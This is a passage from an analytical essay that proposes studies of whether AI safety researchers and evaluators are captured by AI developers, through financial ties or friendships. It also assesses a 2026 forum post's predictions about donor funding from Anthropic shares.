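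The main confounder is reverse causation, since someone who has concluded for good reasons that a developer is careful may come to identify with it. Repeating the survey every year would help show whether the judgment or the identification came first. That requires matching each person's answers over time without learning her name, which is difficult in such a small field, because anyone who says she spent three years at OpenAI before joining a particular evaluator has more or less identified herself.

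The sample would also have to include most of the field. In the Dutch data, the correlation between years spent in finance and identification with it was 0.17. A correlation that weak would be distinguishable from chance among 300 people but probably not among 60. The organisers could check what people say against what they do by scoring evaluators' published reviews on Chesterfield and colleagues' 33 behavioural indicators.

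#### Public statements before and after a job change

For the last study, researchers would collect dated blog posts, interviews and forum comments by 100 people who joined a developer and 100 who stayed outside. They would match each person who joined with someone who stayed outside and had similar earlier views and seniority. The material would cover the two years before the job change and the two years after. Readers who didn't know the author or date would score each statement from 0 to 10 for how critical it was of the developer.

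Suppose the average score falls from 6 to 4 among people who joined and from 6 to 5 among those who stayed outside over the same period. Public evidence then probably explains half of the change among those who joined. The other half could come from the job, and the researchers could ask what about the job mattered. Money would be the better explanation if the extra change was largest among people with the most valuable shares, and friendship would be if it was largest among those who had moved into a house with colleagues.

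Selection before the move is the main confounder. People who are already warming to a company are more likely to apply for a job there, and their views might have kept changing without it, so the record has to begin well before the move. If the future employees were already becoming less critical than their counterparts in those two years, the rest of the trend couldn't be attributed to the job.

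Silence is also hard to interpret, because some staff, including Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic, need approval to publish about their work. Someone who has stopped criticising her employer may not agree with it, so investigators should count silence separately from agreement.

People who leave a developer could be a useful comparison, but many leave because they have already turned against it. The best cases would be people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, though there may be only a handful of them. As Kwak notes, the effect of relationships is also difficult to separate from the effect of hoping for a job in the industry, so investigators would have to ask whether each person wanted to return.

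The blinded review should come first because it is the only one of these studies that randomly assigns who sees the developer's name. The others can reveal patterns but will leave more doubt about what causes them.

#### Who would run them

Critics would reasonably distrust a study of capture that safety researchers ran on themselves. A contributor to ProMarket likes Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's proposal to have inspectors general, the US government's internal watchdogs, look for capture at federal agencies, but worries that the inspectors are already too busy. The contributor also warns that universities aren't fully independent, because they increasingly rely on companies and governments for support.

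A critic and a defender of the researchers could design the studies together. Each would approve the inserted faults and the sample, and publish a prediction before the results were known. They wouldn't need to be neutral, because each would have a reason to catch the other's attempts to skew the studies.

### The 2026 predictions about funding

The spring 2026 forum post about donor-funded oversight predicts what should happen over the following five years if its concern is justified. Money from Anthropic shares should become the dominant source of funding for AI safety nonprofits, at more than 40 per cent of the total. Organisations that have called for binding limits on the most capable AI should grow more slowly than the field as a whole. METR's budget should grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other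 sources outside the industry.

The author would admit being wrong if sources outside the industry provided more than half of the money and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The author didn't know the current shares and called the predictions rough indications of direction rather than clean tests. They still deserve credit for publishing figures that could count against them, which few people on any side of this debate have done.

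If the 40 per cent prediction came true, it would be good evidence of dependence but very poor evidence of capture. The outcome depends mostly on Anthropic's share price, its employees' generosity and how much other donors give. Someone at even odds on capture might think the prediction 60 per cent likely to come true if the field is heading for capture and 55 per cent likely if it isn't. Seeing it come true should then raise her probability of capture to only about 52 per cent. The thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic shares provided 45 per cent of the money and sources outside the industry provided 55 per cent, the prediction would be correct, but the author's funding condition for being wrong would also be met.

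Slower growth for groups that want binding limits is more informative, because donors who were protecting their company would cause it. But donors might also give these groups less because they think the groups do poor work or that money does more good elsewhere. The category is also too broad, because Amodei has called for government power to block unsafe models, and a group that campaigns for such a law might receive a lot of money from Anthropic's employees. The prediction would be a much better test if it covered only limits that Anthropic opposes at the time and compared groups of similar size and track record.

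The prediction about METR is the least useful of the three. If gifts from developers' staff transform the field, METR may grow more slowly because it refuses them, but its slower growth would be weak evidence that the evaluators that accepted them had become more lenient. The exception for government funding also makes the prediction hard to disprove, since METR could grow quickly without contradicting it.

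These predictions are all about money, so testing them would not detect cultural capture. But the expected donations create an unusual opportunity to study material capture. If someone records how critical each safety organisation is of Anthropic and of other developers before most of the shares become available in spring 2027, they can later compare the organisations that accepted the money with those that refused it or never received any. Organisations that accept may have been friendlier to begin with, so the important figure is how much each one's criticism changes.

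### Results that should change people's minds

Critics who allege cultural capture should concede if reviewers find as many faults in their friends' reports as in anonymous ones, and if people who join developers don't become gentler in their criticism than comparable people outside. The critics could still fairly reply that a study of 120 people might miss a small effect. They should argue that reviewers were more impartial than usual because they knew they were being studied only if they raised that objection before seeing the results.

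Defenders of the researchers should concede if researchers friendly to a developer miss mistakes in a document that carries its name but catch them when the name is removed. Better evidence can't explain the difference, because the document is otherwise the same. Defenders should also be worried if people who join a developer become less critical of it but stay just as critical of its rivals, and can't say what they learned that changed their minds. Confidential information might explain a few such cases but not dozens, since an outsider given access could confirm at least some of it.

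Kwak's cultural explanation should be preferred to the financial one if researchers' leniency toward AI developers follows friendships rather than shareholdings, and survives after they have sold their shares and left the industry. The financial explanation should be preferred if the leniency disappears when a donor withdraws. If both patterns appear in different people, it makes more sense to study which groups of researchers each theory fits than to choose between the theories.

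Evidence that the researchers haven't been captured wouldn't settle whether developers are using them to capture government, since a company can quote honest findings too. People who make that accusation should drop it if the laws that developers support with safety arguments cost the leading companies at least as much as their smaller rivals.
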